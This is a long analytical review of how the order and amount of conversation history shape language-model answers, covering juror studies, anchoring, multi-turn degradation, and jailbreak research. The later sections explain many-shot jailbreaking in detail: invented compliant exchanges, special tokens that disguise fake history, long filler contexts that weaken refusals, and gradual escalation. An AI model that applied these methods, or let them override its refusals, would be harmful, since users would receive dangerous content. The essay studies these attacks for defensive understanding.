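Most of these experiments differ greatly from a real trial. Qiao and Lagnado's took nine minutes. Pennington and Hastie used students and a tape, and Engel and colleagues showed each piece of evidence once, on a screen, and didn't let participants go back. A real jury may sit for days, during which lawyers preview the evidence, witnesses repeat it and lawyers review it in closing arguments. Engel and colleagues concede that these conditions could eliminate the effects they found.

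The experiments above measured what individuals thought, but real jurors also have to persuade one another. A group could correct an individual's order effect, or amplify it if most members share it. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, found 206 studies of real or mock juries that deliberated.

Interviews with real jurors don't settle how much closing arguments influence them. Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should The Prosecutor Get The Last Word?*, cites a study of 66 trials in which 88% of the jurors interviewed called closing arguments important. In two other studies, only 4% and 6% ranked them the most important part of a trial. Mitchell, a trial lawyer who would like closing arguments to matter, points out that judges tell jurors not to treat them as evidence, so jurors may be reluctant to admit their influence. Jurors may also not know what influenced them.

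Some of these shortcomings matter less for predicting what a language model does. A model that reads eight facts and gives a verdict is in much the same position as Qiao and Lagnado's participants, and has no fellow jurors to argue with. Memory is a bigger difference, because a chat model usually receives the full history at every turn. An explanation based on fading memory, which Miller and Campbell's results seem to require, may therefore not apply.

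### Predictions for a model that judges turn by turn

The most useful experiment would give a language model the same conflicting facts in both orders and ask for a verdict either after every fact or only at the end. In the second version, the model's earlier turns can be neutral replies such as "Noted." Jury research predicts recency when the language model judges at every turn. For a single verdict at the end, the belief-adjustment model also predicts recency if the case is complex, while the story model gives no reason to expect the last side to win. If giving verdicts along the way produces primacy, the language model is sticking to its earlier answers, which Engel and colleagues' participants did not do.

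The updating rule makes testable predictions. Order should not matter when all the facts point the same way. When two facts conflict, halving the strength of one should halve the gap between the two orders, regardless of the model's initial estimate. The recency effect should weaken as the list of facts grows, and may turn into a primacy effect. The prediction about length is the least certain, because a language model doesn't get tired.

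To test whether a model builds a story from the evidence, an experimenter can keep the prosecution first and scramble the order of events within one side's evidence. Among Pennington and Hastie's students, scrambling either side's evidence reduced verdicts in that side's favor by more than 20 points. A model that returns the same verdicts with ordered and scrambled evidence is probably weighing the facts without building a story from them.

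Biased reading must be measured separately from recency. The model can rate an ambiguous fact after stating which side it favours, and a fresh copy that has seen nothing else can rate the same fact. If the first rating is consistently closer to the favoured side, the model is interpreting evidence to fit that side, as Carlson and Russo's jurors did. Its verdicts may still show recency, so neither result can replace the other.

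An irrelevant number in an early turn should pull a later estimate towards it, and a second number at the opposite extreme should only partly reverse that effect. The judges' shift of about a third of the distance between two demands is a rough benchmark.

The updating rule for jurors can be stretched to cover a language model deciding whether to refuse a request. Suppose the model treats each message as evidence about whether the user means well, and that a friendly message and an alarming request have the strengths used in the worked example. If the friendly message comes first, the model's belief in the user's good intentions ends at 0.455. If the alarming request comes first, it ends at 0.545. Under this rule, the order therefore hurts an attacker who builds up trust before making a forbidden request. The content of the friendly message still helps the attacker, since the alarming request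 alone would have left the belief at 0.35, but the message would help more if it came last.

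## The view that early answers anchor later ones

In Engel and colleagues' study, participants judging a theft case did not seem bound by the verdict they favoured halfway through. Language models may be more strongly bound by their earlier answers, because those answers stay in the conversation history word for word.

In its strongest form, the view is that a model commits to an answer too early and then cannot abandon it. Given an incomplete request, the model guesses whatever is missing and answers anyway, and the answer stays in the history with those guesses built in. When the user later supplies the real facts, the model edits the old answer rather than working the problem out again, so some of the guesses survive. The leftover setting that caused a bug in the t-SNE program is a small example. If the view also holds for refusals, an attacker should benefit from getting the model to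 agree to something early, because it will be slow to back out, but should find it hard to persuade a model that has already refused.

### A task revealed piece by piece

The main evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), which takes tasks that models do well when they get the whole instruction at once and splits each instruction into pieces that a user reveals over several turns.

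One example is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he will take to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. In the split version, the first message only asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that he is fighting his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60 in total, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

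Suppose the pieces arrive in that order and the model answers after the fourth. Three hours is a good answer at that point. When the melting comes up, a model that starts again will get 5 hours. A model that adjusts its old answer might reason that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that making 24 more takes 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. That calculation leaves out the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

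In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation and rewording it. Nobody told the model under test that more pieces would follow. On tasks marked right or wrong, the conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model could fail several times and still get full marks. The researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that errors in the simulation had hurt the model in fewer than 2% of them.

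They tested 15 models on six tasks, which were writing Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, answers to maths problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. With 600 instructions and ten runs of each, this came to more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% in maths and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The average fall, relative to the score with the full instruction, was 39%. (One of their figure captions gives 35%, but their table of results agrees with 39%.)

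More capable models lost about as much of their original score as weaker ones. The small Llama-3.1-8B kept 62.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%. The two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did about as badly as the rest.

Splitting an instruction into pieces changes its wording, which could itself lower scores. As a control, the researchers gave models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. Scores averaged about 95% of those with the original instruction, so rewording explains little of the drop.

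Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times, which let them test whether the models had become less able or only less reliable. They measured best-case ability by a model's 90th-percentile score on an instruction, and unreliability by the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Best-case ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same instruction ended up about 50 points apart.

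Anchoring could produce this split between best-case ability and unreliability, but so could other causes. If anchoring is responsible, a model that can solve a problem but sometimes starts badly will do well in some runs and fail in others. But on a task marked right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for a perfect best-case score, so anything that cut the chance of success from 95% to 60% on every problem would increase unreliability and leave best-case ability almost unchanged.

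In a follow-up experiment, the researchers lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, GPT-4o's unreliability dropped from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the full instructions at once. In conversations it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a one-token difference in an early reply can apparently change the course of the conversation.

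Another experiment split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became unreliable with only two pieces, so a long conversation isn't necessary for the problem to appear. In a third experiment, the same two models translated a German document two sentences at a time, and their scores did not fall. The anchoring view predicts this, because a new sentence doesn't make the translation of an earlier one wrong.

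### What early answers leave behind

In the maths and coding conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it first tried in the last fifth, with scores rising steadily in between. A model that answers early still gets all the remaining pieces and may answer again, so something about the early attempt seems to lower the score.

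Comparing early and late answers doesn't show whether answering early causes the errors, because nobody assigned the timing at random. Some problems may both lead a model to answer early and be harder to get right. An experiment that forced the same model to answer the same problem early in some runs and late in others would settle this.

The length of the answers is better evidence that material from earlier answers survives in later ones. In conversations, final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction given all at once, and they grew with each attempt. Even when the answers were entirely correct, programs were 27% longer and database queries 14% longer. A correct program doesn't need the extra code, so it is probably left over from earlier attempts. Models also did better on five of the six tasks when their replies were short, perhaps because short replies contain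 fewer guesses.

In Laban and Hayashi's summary task, each turn introduced new documents that the summaries had to cite, so the citations showed which turns a model drew on. After two turns, models cited both batches about equally. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns. Models also cited documents from the first turn more often than those from the middle turns.

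This result only partly fits the anchoring view. If models simply carried old summaries forward, documents from the second turn should have done nearly as well as those from the first, since they had been available for almost as long. Documents from the last turn also did well, a recency effect that one would not expect from a model anchored to its first answer.

### The rival reading: a misunderstood user

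Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, agree that performance falls in multi-turn conversations, but argue that the model can still do the task and has misinterpreted what the user wants. They consider early guessing reasonable, because training rewards helpfulness and tends to penalise evasive replies. In their view, the problem starts when the user responds to a wrong answer only by adding another fact, which the user means as a correction but the model treats as approval.

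They express the idea as a sum over everything the user might want:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

Liu and colleagues argue that conversation impairs a model's ability to work out what the request is, but not its ability to carry out a known request. When the request is unclear, a model defaults to what an average user would want. They don't expect larger models to fix this, because a larger model has a better estimate of what the average user wants but no more information about the current user.

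They repeated four of the six tasks on three models, two of them newer. They also put the pieces in a logical order, in case the original conversations had been confusing only because of how the pieces were arranged.

| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, rewritten by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

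(For GPT-5.2 with the full instruction, they print an average of 92.7%, but the four task scores average 91.1%.)

GPT-5.2 lost 47% of its score, more than the much older GPT-4o-mini, which lost 38%. The problem still existed in early 2026, although three models are a small sample. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 series, and it is uncertain how much those models' scores would fall.

The last column shows their remedy, in which a second model, the mediator, rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The answering model sees only that request. Another model writes the mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with instructions that worked. The remedy recovered about 60% of the loss. For GPT-4o-mini, plainly summarizing the conversation or looking up stored facts recovered very little, which suggests that forgetting is not the main problem.

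The rewritten request leaves out the model's old answers, so the anchoring view also predicts the recovery that Liu and colleagues take as evidence that intent was the problem. One of the sample rules for the mediator is to take details only from the user and ignore the AI's responses, which an anchoring theorist would also advise.

Their theoretical argument also has a gap. They argue that the conversation lacks the information needed to settle the intent because users leave things out. But in these simulations all of that information is there by the last turn, and models that receive the same pieces as a list do nearly as well as they do with the original instruction.

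They also point out that the relative loss is similar in all 15 of the original models. They put this loss at about 60%, but that is the share of the score the models kept, so the loss was about 40%. Shared assumptions about the average user might explain the similarity, but so might a shared tendency to build on earlier answers.

The two readings predict different results when the user finally states everything clearly but the old answers remain in the history. If misread intent is the whole problem, a complete restatement should fix it. Laban and Hayashi tried a closing message that repeated every piece. GPT-4o scored 76.6% with the message, 59.1% without it, and 90.9% when it saw the same pieces with no conversation before them. The restatement therefore left a gap of about 14 points, which favours anchoring, although the extra text may itself have been a distraction. The 17.5-point gain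 from the message shows that scattered or misread intent matters too, though some of the gain may come from having one more attempt.

The reverse test deletes the model's replies and keeps the user's fragments. The two readings are still more similar than they first appear, because a model can wrongly treat a new fact as approval of its answer only if it has already answered.

### Anchoring by numbers

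Language models also show the numerical anchoring that Tversky and Kahneman made famous. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. Sixty of the questions take two turns. The user first asks, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asks how many it has. The other forty put an irrelevant number before the question, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight.

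For the two-turn questions, the researchers asked each one 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

anchoring index = |median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the answers moved as far as the anchors did. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment gives an index of 20/55, or 0.36, and the judges who heard different sentencing demands had about the same index. The models' averages ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, slightly below the judges, to 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B, considerably above them.

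Huang and colleagues counted a two-turn question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. For irrelevant numbers, they required a significant difference and an average change of more than 20%. By these criteria, anchoring affected 22% of questions for Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, and 61% for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B. These shares somewhat overstate anchoring because neither measure accounts for direction. An answer that moves away from the anchor, which is a contrast effect, also counts as anchored.

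The researchers then looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B. They disrupted the model's processing of a question and restored its internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the original answer back. The anchor number and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered, but only in the early layers, before the middle of the network. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", hardly mattered. This is some evidence against the view that early answers anchor later ones, since the anchor here was the user's number. But the result comes from one small model and ten questions, and a one-word verdict is much less of a commitment than a page of code. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) extends this work by looking for the connections between components that carry the effect.

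A model's confidence seems to affect anchoring more than its knowledge does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* summarizes Owusu and Feldman's *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (2026) as finding that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, while unsure models remain easy to anchor even when they are accurate. If so, the confidence that protects a model from an irrelevant number might also make a wrong first answer harder to correct.

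In SynAnchors, the two reasoning models had the lowest shares of anchored questions, which suggests that reasoning helps somewhat. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B to set out a standard for its answer before giving it reduced its share from 34.7% to 24.7%, but the same prompt did not reduce Qwen2.5-7B's share. However, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found that no amount of additional reasoning reduced anchoring. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but five questions are too few to be sure of the effect. The reasoning models in SynAnchors may have done well because they were large and recent.

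Newer models seem much harder to anchor with irrelevant numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, with anchors set at one and a half times the true value and at two-thirds of it. When the prompt attributed the number to a random-number generator, the answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 barely moved. Those of the small Qwen3-8B moved almost all the way to the random number, with an anchoring index of about 0.95 on a logarithmic scale. But GPT-6.1 Sol had already answered many of the questions correctly in a preliminary round, and an anchor is unlikely to affect answers a model can already get right. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions whose answers are uncertain.

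Jhang also presented the same numbers as coming from a reliable source, because it is sensible to follow a plausible hint but not a random number. AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and it tests several ways an anchor can enter the prompt. Without that distinction, a high anchoring score may only show that a model makes reasonable use of what its user tells it.

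### Judges shown an earlier score

The same doubt applies to a study of models as judges. Developers often use one model to mark another's work, and a rejected text may be marked again with the first score still attached. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts contained only the text and the marking criteria. Others also included a note that the text was a revision, along with its attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark.

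Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note was present. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, which reduced the share of texts they passed by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed.

If the earlier score were a true anchor, a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when the note appeared, but the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. On a summary, however, its score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score. The first result looks less like anchoring than like an inference that a rejected text must have something wrong with it. That inference would be reasonable, because nobody told the models that the scores were random. The design also cannot separate the effect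 of the score from that of the attempt number, because the two always appeared together.

A second test used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had already labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an older model had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The researchers then attached a wrong label to the other 219 messages, which the older model had got right, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Whatever the cause, seeing an earlier wrong label made GPT-4.1 less useful as a second opinion.

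Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier label removed the average loss of accuracy in this second group. A similar warning did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, and asking it to reason step by step on that task increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

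## The view that repeated examples set the pattern

If one wrong label in the history can mislead a model that is checking another model's work, a hundred bad examples might do far more. On the pattern view, a model treats the history as a set of worked examples and writes whatever would come next. This is in-context learning, with the conversation supplying the examples. In the strongest version, the effect depends only on how many examples there are and how consistent they are, not on their order or whether the model wrote them.

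Experiments can distinguish this view from anchoring. An anchored model gives special weight to its first answer, while a model that follows a pattern gives the first answer no more weight than the tenth, so one bad reply among twenty good ones should do little harm. Refusals also count as examples, so on this view a user's fourth request, after three refusals, should be less likely to succeed than the first. An attacker therefore gains most by writing the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's.

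### The many-shot attack

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested the idea by filling the context with up to several hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, then putting the real request at the end. Earlier researchers had tried this with a handful of examples. Using hundreds became practical only when context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million over the course of 2023. Anthropic's account of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking*, compares a million-token window to several long novels. The basic attack needs a programmer's access to the model, because ordinary chat apps don't let users insert invented replies.

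The researchers attacked five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. They asked all five yes-or-no questions about personality, after showing them examples in which the assistant gave psychopathic answers. After about 128 examples, every model gave such answers nearly every time. Most of the other experiments used only Claude 2.0.

Anil and colleagues sum up the Claude 2.0 results by saying that the attack fails completely with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. That is a fair description of some tasks. Getting the model to insult users was easier, since the success rate passed 50% at around eight examples and 90% at 256. Harmful requests were harder, as these success rates show:

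| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at 205 examples, which took up nearly 70,000 tokens.

The examples had to vary, but they did not have to match the topic of the final request. When the final request was for help with deception, examples only about discrimination failed, while examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception itself. In most other categories, leaving out the matching topic weakened the attack, though it still improved with more examples. The model seems to need varied examples to pick up a general pattern, such as that this assistant answers every request. Merely copying the nearest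 example would not produce these results.

### The power law

Success rates are a poor guide when an attack almost never works, because 0% at four examples and 0% at eight could hide real progress. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable the model found a given harmful answer, whether or not it would have produced one. They found that the measurements follow a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer | *n* examples)] = C × *n*^(−α) + K

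P is the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after reading *n* examples, and E is the average over many questions. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the result zero or positive. The whole left side is the expected negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the harmful answer is more probable.

On the right side, C sets the starting level, and α sets how quickly the value falls as the number of examples grows. The value cannot fall below K, however many examples are added.

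Suppose C is 4, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With one example, the value is 4, which for a single question means a probability of about 2%. With 16 examples the value falls to 1 (37%), and with 256 it falls to 0.25 (78%). Each fourfold increase in the number of examples halves the value, whether from 1 to 4 or from 64 to 256. If K were 1 instead, 256 examples would give a probability of only 29%, and no number of examples would raise it above 37%.

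A falling value does not guarantee a successful attack. The probability of the harmful answer is practically the success rate for a yes-or-no question, but for a long answer it is the probability of one exact wording, which is always tiny. In the tests with harmful requests, the values were in the hundreds even when the attack was working. The formula also gives infinity at zero examples, so Anil and colleagues tried a version with one more parameter, which fitted small numbers of examples better.

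The same power law fits harmless tasks. The researchers gave the base model behind Claude 2.0, before its training as an assistant, increasing numbers of examples from six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including logic puzzles and trivia. The right answers became more likely along the same kind of curve. The simplest explanation is that the model picks up both harmless tasks and bad behaviour through ordinary in-context learning. Anil and colleagues rightly call this similarity only some evidence, because quite different processes can produce power laws.

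They give two more reasons to believe this. Changing the labels that marked who was speaking shifted the curve's starting level but hardly affected its slope. When they used unrelated words as labels, the model's internal representation of those words came to resemble that of the real labels within a few examples, so the model was evidently learning the format as it read.

Anil and colleagues also worked out how such a law could arise. Suppose the model extracts something from each example and uses the average of the results to answer the final question. As examples accumulate, the average settles down and the expected success rate approaches its limit, with a remaining gap proportional to 1/*n*, a power law with an exponent of 1. The order of the examples would not affect such a model's answer, because an average is the same whatever the order of its terms. But nobody has shown that real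 models work like this, and the sketch does not explain why α differs from one model to another.

Differences in α matter because they determine whether the attack gets easier as models grow. Among versions of Claude 2.0 of different sizes, the larger ones had a higher α, so they learned the harmful pattern from fewer examples. This result does not hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same α for every size fitted two harmless tasks well, one of them school mathematics. On those two tasks, larger models started out better but learned no faster. The formula did not fit the psychopathy questions.

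If harmful and harmless learning share a mechanism, developers may struggle to suppress the harmful kind without damaging the harmless kind. However, Ackerman and Panickssery found the same law in Llama 3.1 8B and flattened it with further training.

### Amount without sequence

The experiments behind the many-shot attack measured the effect of the number of examples, not their order, although the attack is often mentioned together with order effects. Anil and colleagues shuffled their examples, so any advantage of one position over another averaged out. Their curve would look much the same whether every example counted equally or later ones counted somewhat more.

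*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on ordinary in-context learning, which found that a model's answers depend on the order of the examples as well as their content. The strongest version of the pattern view, in which order never matters, is therefore doubtful, and in-context learning does not require it.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closest to directly testing the effect of order in a many-shot attack. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, they repeated each experiment with five random orders of the examples. With their main set of harmful examples, the standard deviation of the success rate across the five runs never exceeded seven percentage points, which suggests that order made little difference. But in many settings all five runs gave exactly the same rate, even when it was well away from 0% or 100%, so the shuffling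 may not have changed the prompts very much. Random shuffling also can't show what would happen if an attacker deliberately put the most persuasive examples first or last.

### Is it the length?

In the experiments on Claude 2.0, the number of examples and the length of the text rose together. Each example added roughly 340 tokens, so 205 examples meant both more evidence of a pattern and far more to read. Kim and colleagues separated the two. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. If the number of examples is what matters, 2,048 should do much better than 128. These are the success rates with the context full:

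| Model | 128 long examples | 512 medium examples | 2,048 short examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.0% | 86.6% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.3% | 84.8% | 80.0% |

In the two models where the attack worked, using sixteen times as many examples did not make it more successful. Kim and colleagues conclude that the length of the context is the main factor and that the number, topic and harmfulness of the examples matter much less. When they replaced the examples with essays or meaningless placeholder text, the attack on the Llama 3.1 models worked about as well as it did with harmful examples, or better. The pattern view can't explain that result, since neither the essays nor the placeholder text contain examples of an assistant complying with a request.

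The conclusion is still too strong. Four of the six models mostly resisted these three sets of examples even when the context was full, so length alone was not enough to break them.

In Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of length was also very uneven. The success rate was 3% with no examples, 49% with two, 0% with sixteen and 4% with 256, then jumped to 85% with 512, which filled the context window. This sudden jump looks more like a model failing to handle so much text than the gradual improvement a power law describes.

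The detailed results on harmfulness are also less clear than the summary. For Llama-3.1-70B, harmless examples beat harmful ones only in short contexts, although Kim and colleagues write that they did so on the Llama models at every length. With eight examples, the success rate was 89.5% for harmless examples and 4.0% for harmful ones. With 512 examples, the ranking reversed, and the rates were 33.1% for harmless examples, 67.7% for an equal mixture and 84.8% for harmful ones. Harmfulness thus made a large difference at the length where the attack worked best.

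The topic of the examples also mattered more than the summary implies. When the context was full, examples about discrimination had a 43% success rate on the same model, while examples about crime had a 100% success rate. On Qwen2.5-14B, the single-topic sets had success rates from 32% to 72%, compared with 14% for the mixed set. The single-topic sets contained more and shorter examples, some with answers from a different source, so topic may not fully explain the differences.

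The strongest evidence against an explanation based on length alone comes from an appendix, where Kim and colleagues report some tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lets programmers turn off its safety filters. The attack succeeded about 14% of the time with no examples and 31.1% of the time with 512 varied harmful examples. When a small set of harmful examples was repeated to make 512, the attack succeeded only 0.8% of the time. With repeated harmless examples, it succeeded 3.0% of the time. In this model, a long repetitive context weakened the attack, and variety mattered as much as Anil and colleagues had found in Claude 2.0.

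### Can both be right?

The two studies addressed different questions and tested different models. Anil and colleagues mainly attacked a commercial model from 2023, while Kim and colleagues mainly attacked newer models whose weights anyone can download. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks. If that training worked, it may have removed the pattern effect before Kim and colleagues tested for it.

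One of their own experiments supports the pattern view. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before its training as an assistant, harmful examples made harmful answers more likely, and harmless examples did not. The trained version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. The pattern effect seems to be present before assistant training, which can weaken it while leaving, or even creating, other weaknesses.

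The choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues used success rates because the likelihood of a harmful answer can rise without the attack working. In Llama-3.1-8B, the likelihood rose steadily with more examples while the success rate stayed near zero. They add that likelihoods tend to rise in any long context. Both points are fair, so the power law alone cannot show how dangerous the attack is. But Anil and colleagues also measured success rates, and those rose too.

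The instructions also differed. Anil and colleagues usually relied on the examples alone. For most of their comparisons, Kim and colleagues preceded the examples with a separate jailbreak instruction that told the model to drop its restrictions. At short lengths, that instruction probably accounted for most of the effect. Harmful examples may then have made the model more likely to refuse, while harmless ones and filler did not, which would explain why harmless material looked so effective. With an ordinary instruction instead, harmful examples had almost no effect on any of the six models until the context was nearly full.

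Examples seem to affect Llama 3.1 8B much more when they look like the assistant's real earlier replies. Ackerman and Panickssery found the model highly susceptible to 48 harmful examples, whereas Kim and colleagues found it almost immune to ten times as many. Ackerman and Panickssery separated the turns with the model's own special tokens, so the examples looked like a genuine history, while Kim and colleagues marked the speakers in plain text. When Ackerman and Panickssery removed the special tokens, the attack stopped working on three of their four sets of questions.

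Both findings can therefore be right for the models and conditions the researchers tested. Varied examples can teach a model a harmful pattern, and a very full context can weaken a model's refusals without teaching it anything. Neither study shows that one of these effects causes every many-shot success.

A later experiment isolates the effect of length better, because it uses no jailbreak instruction and no examples of compliance. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that required software tools, and added up to 200,000 tokens of random text. As the text grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high throughout. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but the results section says it fell by half.

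However, the drop in refusals did not make Grok 4 Fast more useful to an attacker. Its performance on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and its performance on harmful tasks collapsed at about the same point. Counting only refusals would have made this look like a successful jailbreak. The judge in Kim and colleagues' study largely assessed whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so some of their successes at extreme lengths may have been answers of little use. Length also did not push all of these models in the same direction, as it should have if length itself made models comply.

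### Models of 2026

Little is publicly known about how well many-shot attacks work on the leading models of 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack its testers ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, but the published summary covers jailbreaks in general. *Cross Model Vulnerability to Involuntary In Context Learning Attacks IICL* (2026), a security company's test of a related attack that uses in-context examples, covered 100 combinations of model and reasoning mode. Of these, 36 resisted every attempt, and a similar number gave way completely to at least one version of the attack.

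The most informative evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied a related problem. To test whether recklessness would spread, they showed models eight examples of reckless advice about money or extreme sports and then asked unrelated, harmless questions, such as how to cope with loneliness after moving abroad. In one version, the advice appeared as an assistant's earlier answers, and in the other, as extracts from documents the model could consult.

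In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first version produced more bad answers than the second, by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 for sports. With the documents, fewer than 1% of answers were bad. The harmful text was identical in both versions, so neither its content nor its length can explain the gap. The difference was whether the model took the text as behaviour to continue. In another test, the researchers explicitly told the model to continue in the style of some documents. Harmful documents then led to bad answers on 54.3% of unrelated questions, and harmless documents of matching length led to none. For this model, the examples had to be harmful to produce bad answers, contrary to what Kim and colleagues concluded about theirs.

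Other models differed widely. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for financial advice. When Liu and colleagues told Grok to continue the pattern, bad financial advice in the assistant's earlier turns spread to 35.2% of answers, but the same advice in a software tool's output spread to only 1.0%. This contradicts the strong claim that the apparent author of the examples makes no difference, although Gemini did treat the two sources much alike.

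GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, but their test had only 32 answers in each condition and could easily have missed a weak effect. It also measured whether a model's recklessness spreads, whereas a many-shot attack aims to get an answer to a forbidden question. A model could resist either one and still be vulnerable to the other.

More examples did not strengthen the effect in Gemini either. With two examples of bad financial advice, 40.6% of scorable answers were bad, and with eight, 39.7% were. The share dropped to 9.4% with 32 examples and 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. Several models with downloadable weights showed no consistent effect even at 128 examples. From the power law for Claude 2.0, one would expect a rise. But Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this part of the work, so the decline could come from the particular examples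 they added or from the longer prompt.

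## Gradual escalation, and whether its early turns are needed

In gradual escalation, the user starts with a harmless question and moves towards a forbidden request over several messages, each slightly bolder than the last. This takes far fewer turns than a many-shot attack, and the model writes its own replies.

One explanation of why this works is commitment, meaning that each small request the model grants makes it more likely to grant the next. The other is repeated attempts, since a ten-turn conversation gives the attacker ten chances to succeed and a reply to learn from after each failure. Clearing the history before each message should weaken the attack if it relies on commitment, but would make little difference if it relies on repeated attempts.

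### The foot-in-the-door effect

The idea of commitment comes from experiments on people. In *Compliance Without Pressure*, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) asked householders in California to put a large, badly lettered road-safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked about two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Even a small first request about a different cause raised agreement to nearly half. Freedman and Fraser named this the foot-in-the-door technique, and suggested that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

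Later research found a much weaker effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the results of 15 years of experiments in a 1983 meta-analysis. The average effect was small, and nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite one. In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger concluded that several processes are at work, some of which make people less willing to agree. For example, the effect weakens when the same person makes both requests with no delay, as in almost every chatbot conversation. The human research therefore gives little reason to expect effects as large as those attackers report.

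### Escalation as an attack

In a language model, commitment would have to work through the conversation history. Each request the model fulfills adds evidence to that history that the assistant helps with this subject, and the next request goes only slightly further than one it has already fulfilled.

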